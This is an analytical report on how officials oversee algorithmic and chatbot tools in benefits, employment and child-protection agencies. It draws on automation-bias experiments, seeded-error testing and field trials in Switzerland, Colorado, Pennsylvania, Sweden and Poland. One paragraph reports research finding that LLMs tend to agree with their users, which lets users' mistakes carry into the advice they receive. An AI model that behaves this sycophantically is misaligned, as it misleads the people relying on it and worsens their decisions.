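Pupils also usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong answers and then chose the correct one 22 times. Guessing among the four options would have produced about 17 correct answers. An official who rejects a wrong recommendation to refuse a grant has an easier task if the only alternative is to award it, but not if she has to work out the right amount.

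Thirty-six pupils are too few to settle the matter, and Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Longer teaching has also had more promising results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who didn't. Two days later, both groups solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, but half of these questions were poor because they left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils used 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% for the others, while both groups used the good questions about equally often. After using a poor question, workshop pupils asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the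 others. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately.

The pupils had not practised these science problems in the workshop, so what they learned did carry over to new tasks. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against other sources, which is most of what an official does when comparing a summary with a letter.

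Asking good questions matters if officials consult an LLM, because LLMs tend to agree with their users. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' mistakes spread into the advice they received and made their final work worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice but did not stop this. For example, an official who asks whether €27,400 is over the limit will get a correct yes, but the LLM may not check whose income it is.

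Faulty AI suggestions also misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour training course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 of these doctors diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

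The participants closest to public employees were cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that they were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the public and had better calibrated views of AI. This might reflect their training, but it might equally reflect the kind of person who applies to West Point and gets in, since the cadets were not randomly assigned to their education.

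### Knowing the programme's rules

Mrs Doran's official may have needed training in programme rules most, but this kind of training has the least direct evidence of its effects. No trial seems to have taught the rules to one group of reviewers but not another, then compared how many errors each group caught. The closest available evidence comes from comparisons between experts and other people.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about teaching. When participants saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. When the AI's written reasoning was the only explanation, the two groups did not differ significantly.

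Experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better, but their accuracy still fell sharply. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. On those mammograms, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

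People learn much more than rules from years in a job, so these differences are weak evidence of what a course could achieve. In the Los Angeles trial, experience made hardly any difference to caseworkers' scores. An agency could test the value of instruction by teaching the exception to a random half of its staff and comparing the two halves on files where the exception matters.

### Knowing a tool's weak points

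Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a short written warning that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. The warning significantly reduced over-reliance on the model. For a benefits official, the equivalent might be a note that the software performs poorly for households whose circumstances have recently changed.

The wording of an error rate can affect how people respond to an AI's suggestions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to classify invented tissue samples with a simulated AI's help. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another the equivalent, that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third neither figure. Emphasising the errors made students less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

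An official who knows only a system's error rate can't tell which files to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific cue on 72 doctors who already had AI training. Half saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. In Mrs Doran's case, the traffic light would have been green if the three models had read only the tax statement.

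### Whether a warning is enough

The Berlin experiments are strong evidence that knowing about automation bias is not enough to make officials guard against it. Their comparison groups had been warned about the bias, yet four in five of the warned students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment overlooked the first fault that the automated aid missed.

Vicente and Matute also tested a general warning about errors and bias in AI. In their second experiment, the warning made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias and repeat its mistakes when they later worked without it. In the third, with 243 participants, the warning again gave some protection against bias, but people who had the AI's advice still made more errors than people who classified the samples on their own.

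In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online sort images with advice that became worse for part of the experiment. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. The instruction did not improve performance and, if anything, made it worse. Peters told TRR 318, a research centre in Paderborn, that it had "hardly any impact on the use of advice".

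The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That holds up fairly well for warnings, which have given partial protection at best. If "prevented" means "reduced", though, the conclusion is too pessimistic about practice. Among the students Reichenbach and colleagues tested, one early automation failure cut the share who followed the wrong diagnosis by more than three-quarters.

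### The missing feedback

Defenders of training can reply that officials would learn to spot errors if they heard about the ones they missed. On the simulated spacecraft, a missed fault soon drove the oxygen or pressure out of range. But a benefits official seldom hears about a wrongful refusal unless the applicant appeals, and even then the appeal may go to another department and take months.

The feedback officials do get may also be one-sided. Auditors look for money the agency should not have paid, so an official may hear about her wrongful awards but seldom about her wrongful denials. She could reasonably conclude that she is too generous. This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and unreported wrongful denials are hard to count for the same reason that officials don't hear about them.

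The Berlin students' trouble with wrong diagnoses suggests that feedback on only one kind of error would not solve the problem. An agency needs to show officials several kinds of mistake and tell them promptly what they missed.

### Seeded-error testing

A seeded error is a known mistake that an agency places in a reviewer's workload to see whether she catches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a similar proposal to monitor over-reliance on AI with periodic tests of employees or "reliance drills."

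The agency first chooses errors that resemble the tool's real ones. Successful appeals are a convenient source, but they reveal only mistakes that applicants noticed, so specialists should also re-decide a random sample of files. The planted errors should include wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals. For each file, two specialists independently confirm the right decision and note which document or question would reveal the error. If the answer isn't in the file, a reviewer who asks the applicant has caught the error.

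To protect real applicants, the agency plants errors only in copies of closed files. It changes the names and other identifying details in these seeded files and blocks the letters and payments that a decision would normally trigger. If the official phones the applicant, the call has to reach the test team. Staff should know that seeded files exist, but not which ones they are. Real applicants still wait somewhat longer, because two seeded files in a weekly load of forty take up 5% of it.

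The test also needs files with correct recommendations, because otherwise an official who overrode everything would get full marks. Using both kinds of file makes it possible to measure her catch rate, *d*, and her false-alarm rate, *f*.

The number of files depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the agency needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

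files, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 seeded files. If officials catch 48 of them, the true rate plausibly lies between 40% and 60%. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about 384 files.

At two seeded files a week, one official would need 48 weeks to review 96. A team of twelve would need four weeks, but the result would be a rate for the whole team, which might include one person who catches nearly everything and another who catches almost nothing. Comparing 96 files before a course with 96 after it would also not reliably detect a modest improvement. The margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 14 points, so a rise from 50% to 60% could be due to chance.

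Estimating the false-alarm rate calls for even more files. Suppose the team catches 48 of 96 wrong recommendations and overturns 10 of 96 right ones, so *d* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.10. Review then improves on a tool that is right less than about 83% of the time. But the true *f* could plausibly be from 4% to 17%, which would put that limit between 75% and 92%. Using 400 right recommendations would reduce the margin of error on *f* from 6 percentage points to 3.

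Officials can get the missing feedback from the same files if they see the right answer and the relevant document soon after deciding. To learn whether the practice carries over to kinds of error they haven't practiced on, the agency should reserve one kind, such as summaries that omit a death, for the test. A second test six months later, with new files, would show whether the effect lasted.

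## Trials inside working agencies

Case files with planted errors can test whether officials catch those errors, but not what happens to clients once an agency uses a tool every day. To study the effects on clients, researchers have shown working officials real predictions for a random part of their caseload and then followed the clients. The best of these trials come from employment services and child protection rather than benefit or grant decisions.

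### Predicted unemployment in Fribourg

The public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg wanted to identify early which people were at risk of long-term unemployment, so that caseworkers could give them more support. In 2013 and 2014 it tried software that predicted how many days each new job seeker would take to find work. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed the results for 3,183 job seekers and their 86 caseworkers.

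A job seeker usually met the caseworker two or three weeks after registering. The caseworker recorded details such as the person's motivation, self-confidence, salary expectations and quality of applications. The caseworker also forecast how many days the person would take to find work. The software made its own forecast from the recorded details and administrative records, about 250 variables in all. It used a different model for each of twelve groups, defined by age, gender and language region.

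The caseworker then saw the software's forecast in a random half of the cases. According to the trial's registry entry, Arni's *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), the screen showed the predicted number of days, a "job chances barometer" and the caseworker's own forecast for comparison. In the other half, the caseworker saw no software forecast and worked as usual. About three months later, the researchers asked caseworkers for an updated forecast.

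When the developers calibrated the twelve models, their average errors ranged from 58 to 93 days. The software did much worse in the trial, where its predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. The caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. Both were too optimistic, the software by 65 days on average and the caseworkers by 82. The caseworkers did not know how precise the software was.

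### More effort for the wrong group

The predictions had some influence on caseworkers' own forecasts. In the 1,174 cases with both an early and a later forecast, caseworkers who had seen a prediction of up to 90 days lowered their forecast by about 24 days more than those who had not. The difference was small for longer predictions. Caseworkers in both groups also revised their forecasts as they saw how their clients were doing, which makes the software's influence hard to measure.

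The change in behaviour was clearer. The table combines Arni and Körtner's estimates to give the effect of showing the prediction, in percentage points.

| Predicted time to find work | Second meeting within 30 days | In work within 3 months | In work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91–180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

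The agency had wanted meetings to increase most in the bottom row, but they increased most in the top row. The gap between the top and middle rows is unlikely to be due to chance in the first two columns, but it could be at twelve months. People who found work sooner did not end up in worse jobs, judging by their earnings over the next two years.

Among job seekers whose caseworkers saw no prediction, those in the top row, with a predicted duration of up to 90 days, were no more likely to be in work after three months than those in the middle group. Caseworkers who saw the predictions therefore gave extra attention to people whom a very inaccurate tool had labelled as easy cases. People with long predicted durations lost little as a result, but they did not get the extra support the tool was meant to bring them.

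These results warrant some caution. The researchers examined four kinds of caseworker behaviour, and only the meetings changed noticeably, not placements in labour market programmes, required job applications or sanctions. Arni registered the trial in June 2026, long after it ended, so the registration could not commit the researchers to particular outcomes in advance.

### Blame as an explanation

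Arni and Körtner think caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. Swiss employment offices are judged by an index that gives half its weight to getting people back to work quickly, and supervisors discuss performance with caseworkers. If a client stays unemployed for long, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the client was hard to place. A prediction of 80 days makes the second explanation less convincing.

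In their model, the supervisor expects the case to end within *κp* days, where *p* is the prediction and *κ* sets how strict the supervisor is. The caseworker, having seen the prediction, expects the client to need *b* days without extra help. Effort *e* is the share by which the caseworker can shorten that time. To meet the supervisor's benchmark, the caseworker needs

*e* = 1 − *κp*/*b*

Suppose *κ* is 1 and the caseworker expects her client to be unemployed for 100 days. If the prediction is 80 days, she has to shorten the unemployment by 20% to avoid blame. If it is 150 days, she can avoid blame without extra effort. If the prediction is 80 days but she expects 400, she would have to shorten the unemployment by 80%, which may seem hopeless. A second version of the model adds luck, so effort only improves the odds of meeting the benchmark. Effort then improves those odds most when the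 benchmark is demanding but achievable.

The meetings fit this pattern fairly well. When the software and the caseworker both forecast 90 days or less, showing the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. When the software's forecast was short, the increase was about 0 points if the caseworker's forecast was medium and about 6 points if it was long.

Without a prediction, caseworkers did not favour clients they themselves expected to find work quickly. This counts against the rival explanation of cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy clients because quick successes look good or because they think help works best for them. It also counts against a simple preference for pleasant, motivated clients. Arni and Körtner also distinguish their account from research on bail, where a judge who follows a recommendation can blame it if things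 go wrong. The Fribourg software recommended no action, so caseworkers had no recommendation to blame.

But nobody measured blame, and the model is based on the assumption that supervisors could see the predictions and used them to judge caseworkers. The comparison with cases without predictions also allows another explanation. When the software agreed with a caseworker's short forecast, she may have become more certain that the client was close to finding a job and arranged a quick meeting to help finish the search. The researchers did not ask how certain caseworkers were. A new trial could separate the two explanations by hiding the predictions from a random half of the supervisors.

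If the blame account is right, a similar problem could arise with grants. Suppose the energy agency's software labels Mrs Doran's file "simple, 10 minutes". An official who spends 40 minutes reading the letter and phoning her would look slow to a team leader who sees the label, though the same 40 minutes would need no explanation on a file marked "complex". The label would then discourage officials from checking the files where the software had overlooked a difficulty.

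### Risk scores in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial with a more encouraging result in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. They have time for about 30% of the reports. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly selected share of the families. The trial included 4,681 children.

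The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It drew mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Someone read the allegation aloud before a team member looked up the score. Teams did not have to use the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which neither the teams nor the software's developers controlled. They combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. In the latest version of the study, from February 2026, access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. Hospital admissions with injuries fell by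 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though the evidence for that fall is somewhat weaker (*p* = 0.068).

Teams with access to the score chose better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or investigate children with high scores more often. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom these teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

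When teams had the score, their discussion notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

The teams also knew what the score lacked. Before the trial, they practised with examples such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, a case that state law requires them to investigate whatever the score. The trial had no untrained group, and group discussion may also have helped, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

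To test whether the workers were needed, Grimon and Mills calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the score, the estimated harm was no lower than when workers used the score, unless investigations were implausibly effective. The difference was not statistically significant. The automatic rule would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. This evidence is weaker than the rest because no family in the trial had its case decided by the score alone.

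The main result is also less secure than the size of the trial suggests. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not how to combine them. In August 2025, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injury admissions rather than 21%. They have since corrected an error in their statistical software that had made reductions in inequality between groups look highly significant. The estimated reductions are still large but could be due to chance.

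A second randomised trial found a different change in decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk cases. Later reports of maltreatment fell, but such reports are less independent of the placement decision than hospital visits are, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that someone might report.

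The two trials show that a prediction can help experienced staff make better decisions. Their findings apply only partly to benefits, because both trials were about where to direct limited attention, whereas every grant applicant is owed a correct decision.

### The chatbot pilot in Los Angeles

The food-assistance trial with 125 caseworkers was part of a larger evaluation that also included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County with 61 caseworkers from six organisations. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes both. The chatbot answered questions about benefit rules in plain language and linked to its sources. Caseworkers could open it from the website they already used to look up programmes for their clients.

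The pilot compared caseworkers who had the chatbot with a group who did not, but caseworkers were not randomly assigned to the groups. If the organisations keenest on new software got the chatbot, for example, their staff might have improved even without it. The results on how difficult and stressful caseworkers found learning the rules were inconclusive because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey. A library summary of the evaluation, *Helping the Helpers*, nevertheless says that the chatbot made the rules easier to learn, a stronger claim than Chen and colleagues make.

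About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending it an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use fell during the pilot, but it fell less at sites with active training, regular reminders from the organisation and support from colleagues. Nava PBC, which built the chatbot, lists several reasons why people stopped using it. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, wanted information about local shelters that the chatbot lacked, or worried that the rules were out of date and wanted to see when each answer had last been updated.

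Some caseworkers preferred to check each programme's official website. This may be sensible for caseworkers who can't tell whether a chatbot is right, but the number of questions asked doesn't show whether checking led anyone to catch a mistake. The evaluation's headline figure, a 40% average improvement in accuracy, comes from the trial with invented clients. To expect the same gain in daily work, an agency would also have to assume that its staff would keep using the chatbot.

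### When the trial changes the behaviour it measures

In Fribourg, each caseworker saw predictions for only half of her clients. The comparison is fair because the same person handles both groups, but an agency that adopts a tool will normally show its output in every case. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that people may respond differently when they see a recommendation only some of the time.

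Habit is one reason a trial that shows recommendations in only some of an official's files can underestimate a tool's effect. An official who wants to treat all her files alike may largely ignore recommendations that appear in half of them, but start to rely on them when they appear in all. In a simple version of Raji and Liu's model, the probability that she follows a recommendation she would otherwise reject is *b* + *as*, where *s* is the share of her files that show one. Suppose *b* is 0.2, *a* is 0.4, and the tool would raise refusals by 10 percentage points if she always followed it. When half her files show a recommendation, she follows it 40% of the time, and refusals in those files rise by 4 points. When all of them do, she follows it 60% of the time, and refusals rise by 6 points. A trial that showed recommendations in half her files would therefore underestimate the effect of using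 the tool in all of them by a third.

Limited capacity can cause a trial to overestimate what a tool would do at full scale. If the tool marks many files as high-risk, an official can look into only so many before she starts ignoring the marks. A trial that shows her half of them may leave her enough time to respond to each one. Trust also matters, mainly where officials find out about the tool's mistakes, because people who see a tool make mistakes may follow it less.

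Raji and Liu tested these ideas by simulation, using data from a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw a risk score in every second bail case. For some groups of defendants, the estimated effect changed up to tenfold depending on how the researchers divided the scores among simulated judges. Because the simulated judges followed the model's assumptions, this shows how large the distortion could be, not how large it is in practice.

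A social worker who has seen many scores may also start to think differently about families without one, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the benefit. Extra time spent on one group may also leave less for the other, which would exaggerate the benefit. Grimon and Mills looked for both effects and found no clear sign of either, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule them out. In Fribourg, the extra meetings might likewise have partly replaced meetings with clients whose predictions the caseworkers could not see.

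Repeat clients cause a further problem because they can end up in both groups of a trial. Grimon and Mills avoided this by assigning whole households and keeping a family in the same group if someone reported it again. In an earlier trial elsewhere, teams were randomly chosen each day to see scores, so a family reported twice could have one decision made with a score and one without. This mixing would make any later difference between the groups harder to detect.

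The Fribourg caseworkers also had to write down their own forecast in every case, whether or not they then saw the software's. That step may have made them less likely to defer to the software, as the experiments in which people judged first suggest. An agency that bought the software but didn't require the forecast could get a different result. Agencies might be tempted to drop the forecast, because caseworkers disliked the questionnaire so much that most refused to complete it until supervisors made it practically compulsory.

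Raji and Liu's remedy is to randomise officials as well as cases. The energy agency could show recommendations to some officials on every file, to others on half and to the rest on none. If the first two groups differed in how they treated files with a recommendation, the agency would know that how often officials saw recommendations affected their decisions. Specialists could then reassess a sample of files from each group and count the wrongful refusals. This is easier for a grant with fixed conditions than for child protection, where often nobody can say whether a particular visit was necessary.

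Randomising by official requires a larger trial, because one official's decisions tend to resemble each other. With 37 cases per official, as in Fribourg, and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the effective number of cases is the actual number divided by 1 + 36 × 0.05, or 2.8. The 3,183 cases would then be equivalent to about 1,140 independent ones, and a small agency might have too few officials to detect any but a very large effect.

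## Case records and interviews

An agency with too few officials for a trial still has records of what its software recommended and what officials decided. These records seldom show which recommendations were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to identify the wrong ones.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Staff at the county's hotline take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which need an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models used public records to estimate how likely a child was to be placed outside the home or reported again, and the screen showed the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval.

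Some of the scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values, so a family with earlier child-protection cases could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the inputs from the county's records and worked out the score each worker should have seen. Most scores were right or nearly right. A few inputs had changed only because the case had developed, for example when the records now named a different adult as the perpetrator. The researchers left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

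| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so workers must have followed the correct ones somewhat more often than that. They were more sceptical of the mistaken labels but still investigated over half of those cases.

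Call screeners did better when a score was too low. Among calls with scores of 11 to 15 on the screen, they investigated those that should have scored higher about twice as often as the others. The social workers who then visited these families offered services to more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range. Screeners investigated cases that should have been "mandatory" about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. When a score was too high, they clearly investigated less often only in the top range. A benefits agency would have reason to worry about this, because a risk score that is too high can delay an honest claim.

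The tool changed which families the workers chose to investigate, so they did not avoid being misled simply by ignoring it. After its launch, the share of calls investigated among those that deserved the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall share stayed at around 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers had information besides the score. Workers had heard the call, which the models had not used, and they could open the county's data system, which still listed the earlier cases that the score had counted as zero. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The screen did not list the score's inputs. If it had shown "previous cases: 0", a worker might have noticed the fault, or might have believed the zero and looked no further. The researchers could not test these explanations, and they ask whether people hired after the launch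 would do as well.

A "correct" score in this study is only what the model would have produced from the right inputs, so the results concern data errors a worker could discover from the call or the records. They don't show whether anyone would have noticed a model that scored a whole group of families too harshly. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the problem with the queries has since been resolved, and they credit the county with disclosing it.

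### Departures from the Swedish profiling tool

Caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service also departed from their tool's advice, but with less success. The working paper *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied 130,705 recommendations from 2022. The tool used 26 inputs, such as age, earlier unemployment and the median income in the postcode, to predict whether someone would find a job within six months without help. It recommended that people with good prospects look for work on their own and that the rest join a programme, either coaching by a private company or more intensive support such as training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it.

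They departed from 13.5% of recommendations overall, 9.3% when the tool recommended independent search and 53.7% when it recommended a programme. Because the tool recommended independent search about ten times as often, the departures still put more people into programmes than the tool would have.

Rambjer used the booking system to compare caseworkers who often departed from the advice with those who rarely did. Job seekers picked a time for a remote meeting and got whichever caseworker was assigned to it, so both kinds of caseworker had much the same clients. Comparing job seekers by whether their caseworker followed the advice would be misleading, since caseworkers probably depart from it for unusual people. Compared with never departing, departing at the average rate lowered the share of clients in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months the effect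 on employment was no longer clear, although estimated earnings over the year were still about 3% lower.

Rambjer attributes most of the early loss to which people caseworkers chose for programmes rather than how many they chose. Some of it could also have arisen because people on a programme have less time to look for work.

### Who is at risk and who benefits

A forecast of who will stay unemployed does not say whom a programme would help. Suppose that there is one place and two candidates:

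| | Chance of a job without the programme | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Björn | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

A tool that predicts the first column perfectly would give the place to Anna, who is at greater risk, but giving it to Björn would do more for employment. To know this, the agency would have to estimate how each of them would fare with and without the programme, and it can observe only one of those outcomes for each person. Rambjer contrasts this with pretrial detention, where detaining the riskiest defendants prevents the most misconduct, so a good forecast of risk also identifies where detention has the largest effect.

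An agency may still prefer Anna because she needs help more. The Swedish service aimed both to help people at high risk and to raise employment. A caseworker could therefore, in principle, improve on a perfect forecast by recognising people like Björn.

On average, the Swedish caseworkers did no better than the tool on either aim. Rambjer measured how well they identified need by the employment rate of the people they left to search for work independently, which should be high if caseworkers choose well. That rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the tool had chosen, and only a fifth of caseworkers beat the tool. The comparison relies on an estimate of how people sent to programmes would have done without a programme, which Rambjer extrapolated from differences between caseworkers.

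The tool's choices were only 1.8 points better than random assignment on the same measure. It was also trained on incomplete records. When the service checked case files by hand, 20–25% mentioned jobs or studies that were missing from its registers. The service replaced the tool in April 2023 with one that it says is more accurate and that lists the factors behind each recommendation.

Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for private coaching. The table shows outcomes for people released to search on their own, in percentage points above or below the 55.6% expected under random assignment.

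| Recorded reason | People | Full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good prospects of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already gets help from a job-transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

Caseworkers who saw good prospects were apparently right more often than chance, though the benchmark is an average for all job seekers and these people had been unemployed for longer than most. When caseworkers gave in to a refusal, the people they released rarely found work. The programme's rules excluded the people in the third and fourth rows, so releasing them was correct even though few found jobs. Similarly, an official may be right to refuse a grant to a household above the income limit, even if the house is very cold.

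Caseworkers' departures from the tool's recommendations also reduced one apparent distortion. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer estimates that this gap was larger than the two groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes, which brought the shares to 15.3% and 12.7%. They may have done this without noticing the distortion. Their departures lowered employment among Swedish-born people and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants.

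These findings apply better to waiting lists than to fixed grant conditions, because checking whether Mrs Doran's income is below €24,000 doesn't require a forecast. But if the energy agency gives priority to the households most likely to fall ill from cold, it may insulate houses where insulation would help little because the real problem is damp or a broken boiler.

### The Polish override rate

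The best-known figure on how rarely officials override software recommendations comes from Poland, where employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019. Profile II gave access to the widest range of services, while Profile III, which covered about a third of people, gave access to almost none. Software used its records to fill in 8 answers on a 24-question form, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. A formula converted the answers into points and produced a proposed profile, which the counsellor could change.

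*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 170. The figure comes from a 2015 ministry document, so it can describe only the tool's early period. A later article, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), puts the share "below 4 per cent". The two figures are compatible, but the second allows for a rate almost seven times as high, so it is safer to say that counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 25. About half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one profile.

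Such a low rate is not reassuring, because there was little reason to think the profiles were nearly always right. Internal documents that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained show that the ministry adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. Nobody had tested whether the profiles matched what people needed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, add that the data were unreliable and that the formula followed assumptions made in advance. Counsellors had no good standard for judging whether a profile was wrong.

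The rate also misses changes that counsellors made before the software proposed anything. When a counsellor steers the answers towards the profile she wants, the log records agreement with the software. The form listed 22 possible reasons why a client found it difficult to take up work, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. For a homeless client, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the missing address was the problem, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure such clients ended up in profile III whatever their score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article on the website of a Berlin internet research institute, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the client expected.

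Staff who agreed with the algorithm's result did not necessarily approve of the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why staff who criticised the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. They point to policy, office conditions and hidden workarounds.

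### Working conditions

Researchers have mostly explained over-reliance by how people think. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, proposes studying the setting as well, and sorts the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The framework helps explain why the same person might catch an error in one office and miss it in another. It does not show how much each influence matters, and in practice they overlap. For instance, an official with too many files has less time to use her professional knowledge.

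Caseload and time are the most obvious obstacles. In 2014, Polish counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed clients each. That December, profiling interviews lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Some counsellors skipped questions because they thought they knew the answers. A client who had turned down several jobs could then seem unmotivated, even if she had good reasons or her situation had changed. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had time to look through a family's records.

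Requiring permission discourages overrides less than one might expect. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case, yet they closed about a third of them. Polish counsellors only had to type a justification, but the software warned them that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect those changes. Perhaps it is easier to persuade a nearby supervisor than to leave a written record for a distant ministry, though the two jobs differ too much to be sure.

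Approval rules can also affect which mistakes officials correct. In Sweden in 2022, a caseworker needed a committee's approval to give someone private coaching against the tool's advice, but not to withdraw the coaching. If a grant agency required approval only for awards that the software had advised against, its officials could correct wrongful awards more easily than wrongful denials.

Officials can also lack access to the source data, though Allegheny's workers could check the records behind the score. Swedish caseworkers could correct an input and run the tool again. When the tool had already made a recommendation at registration, new information at the first meeting changed it in 5% of cases. Clients in Poland might have caught mistakes, but they could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal the profile.

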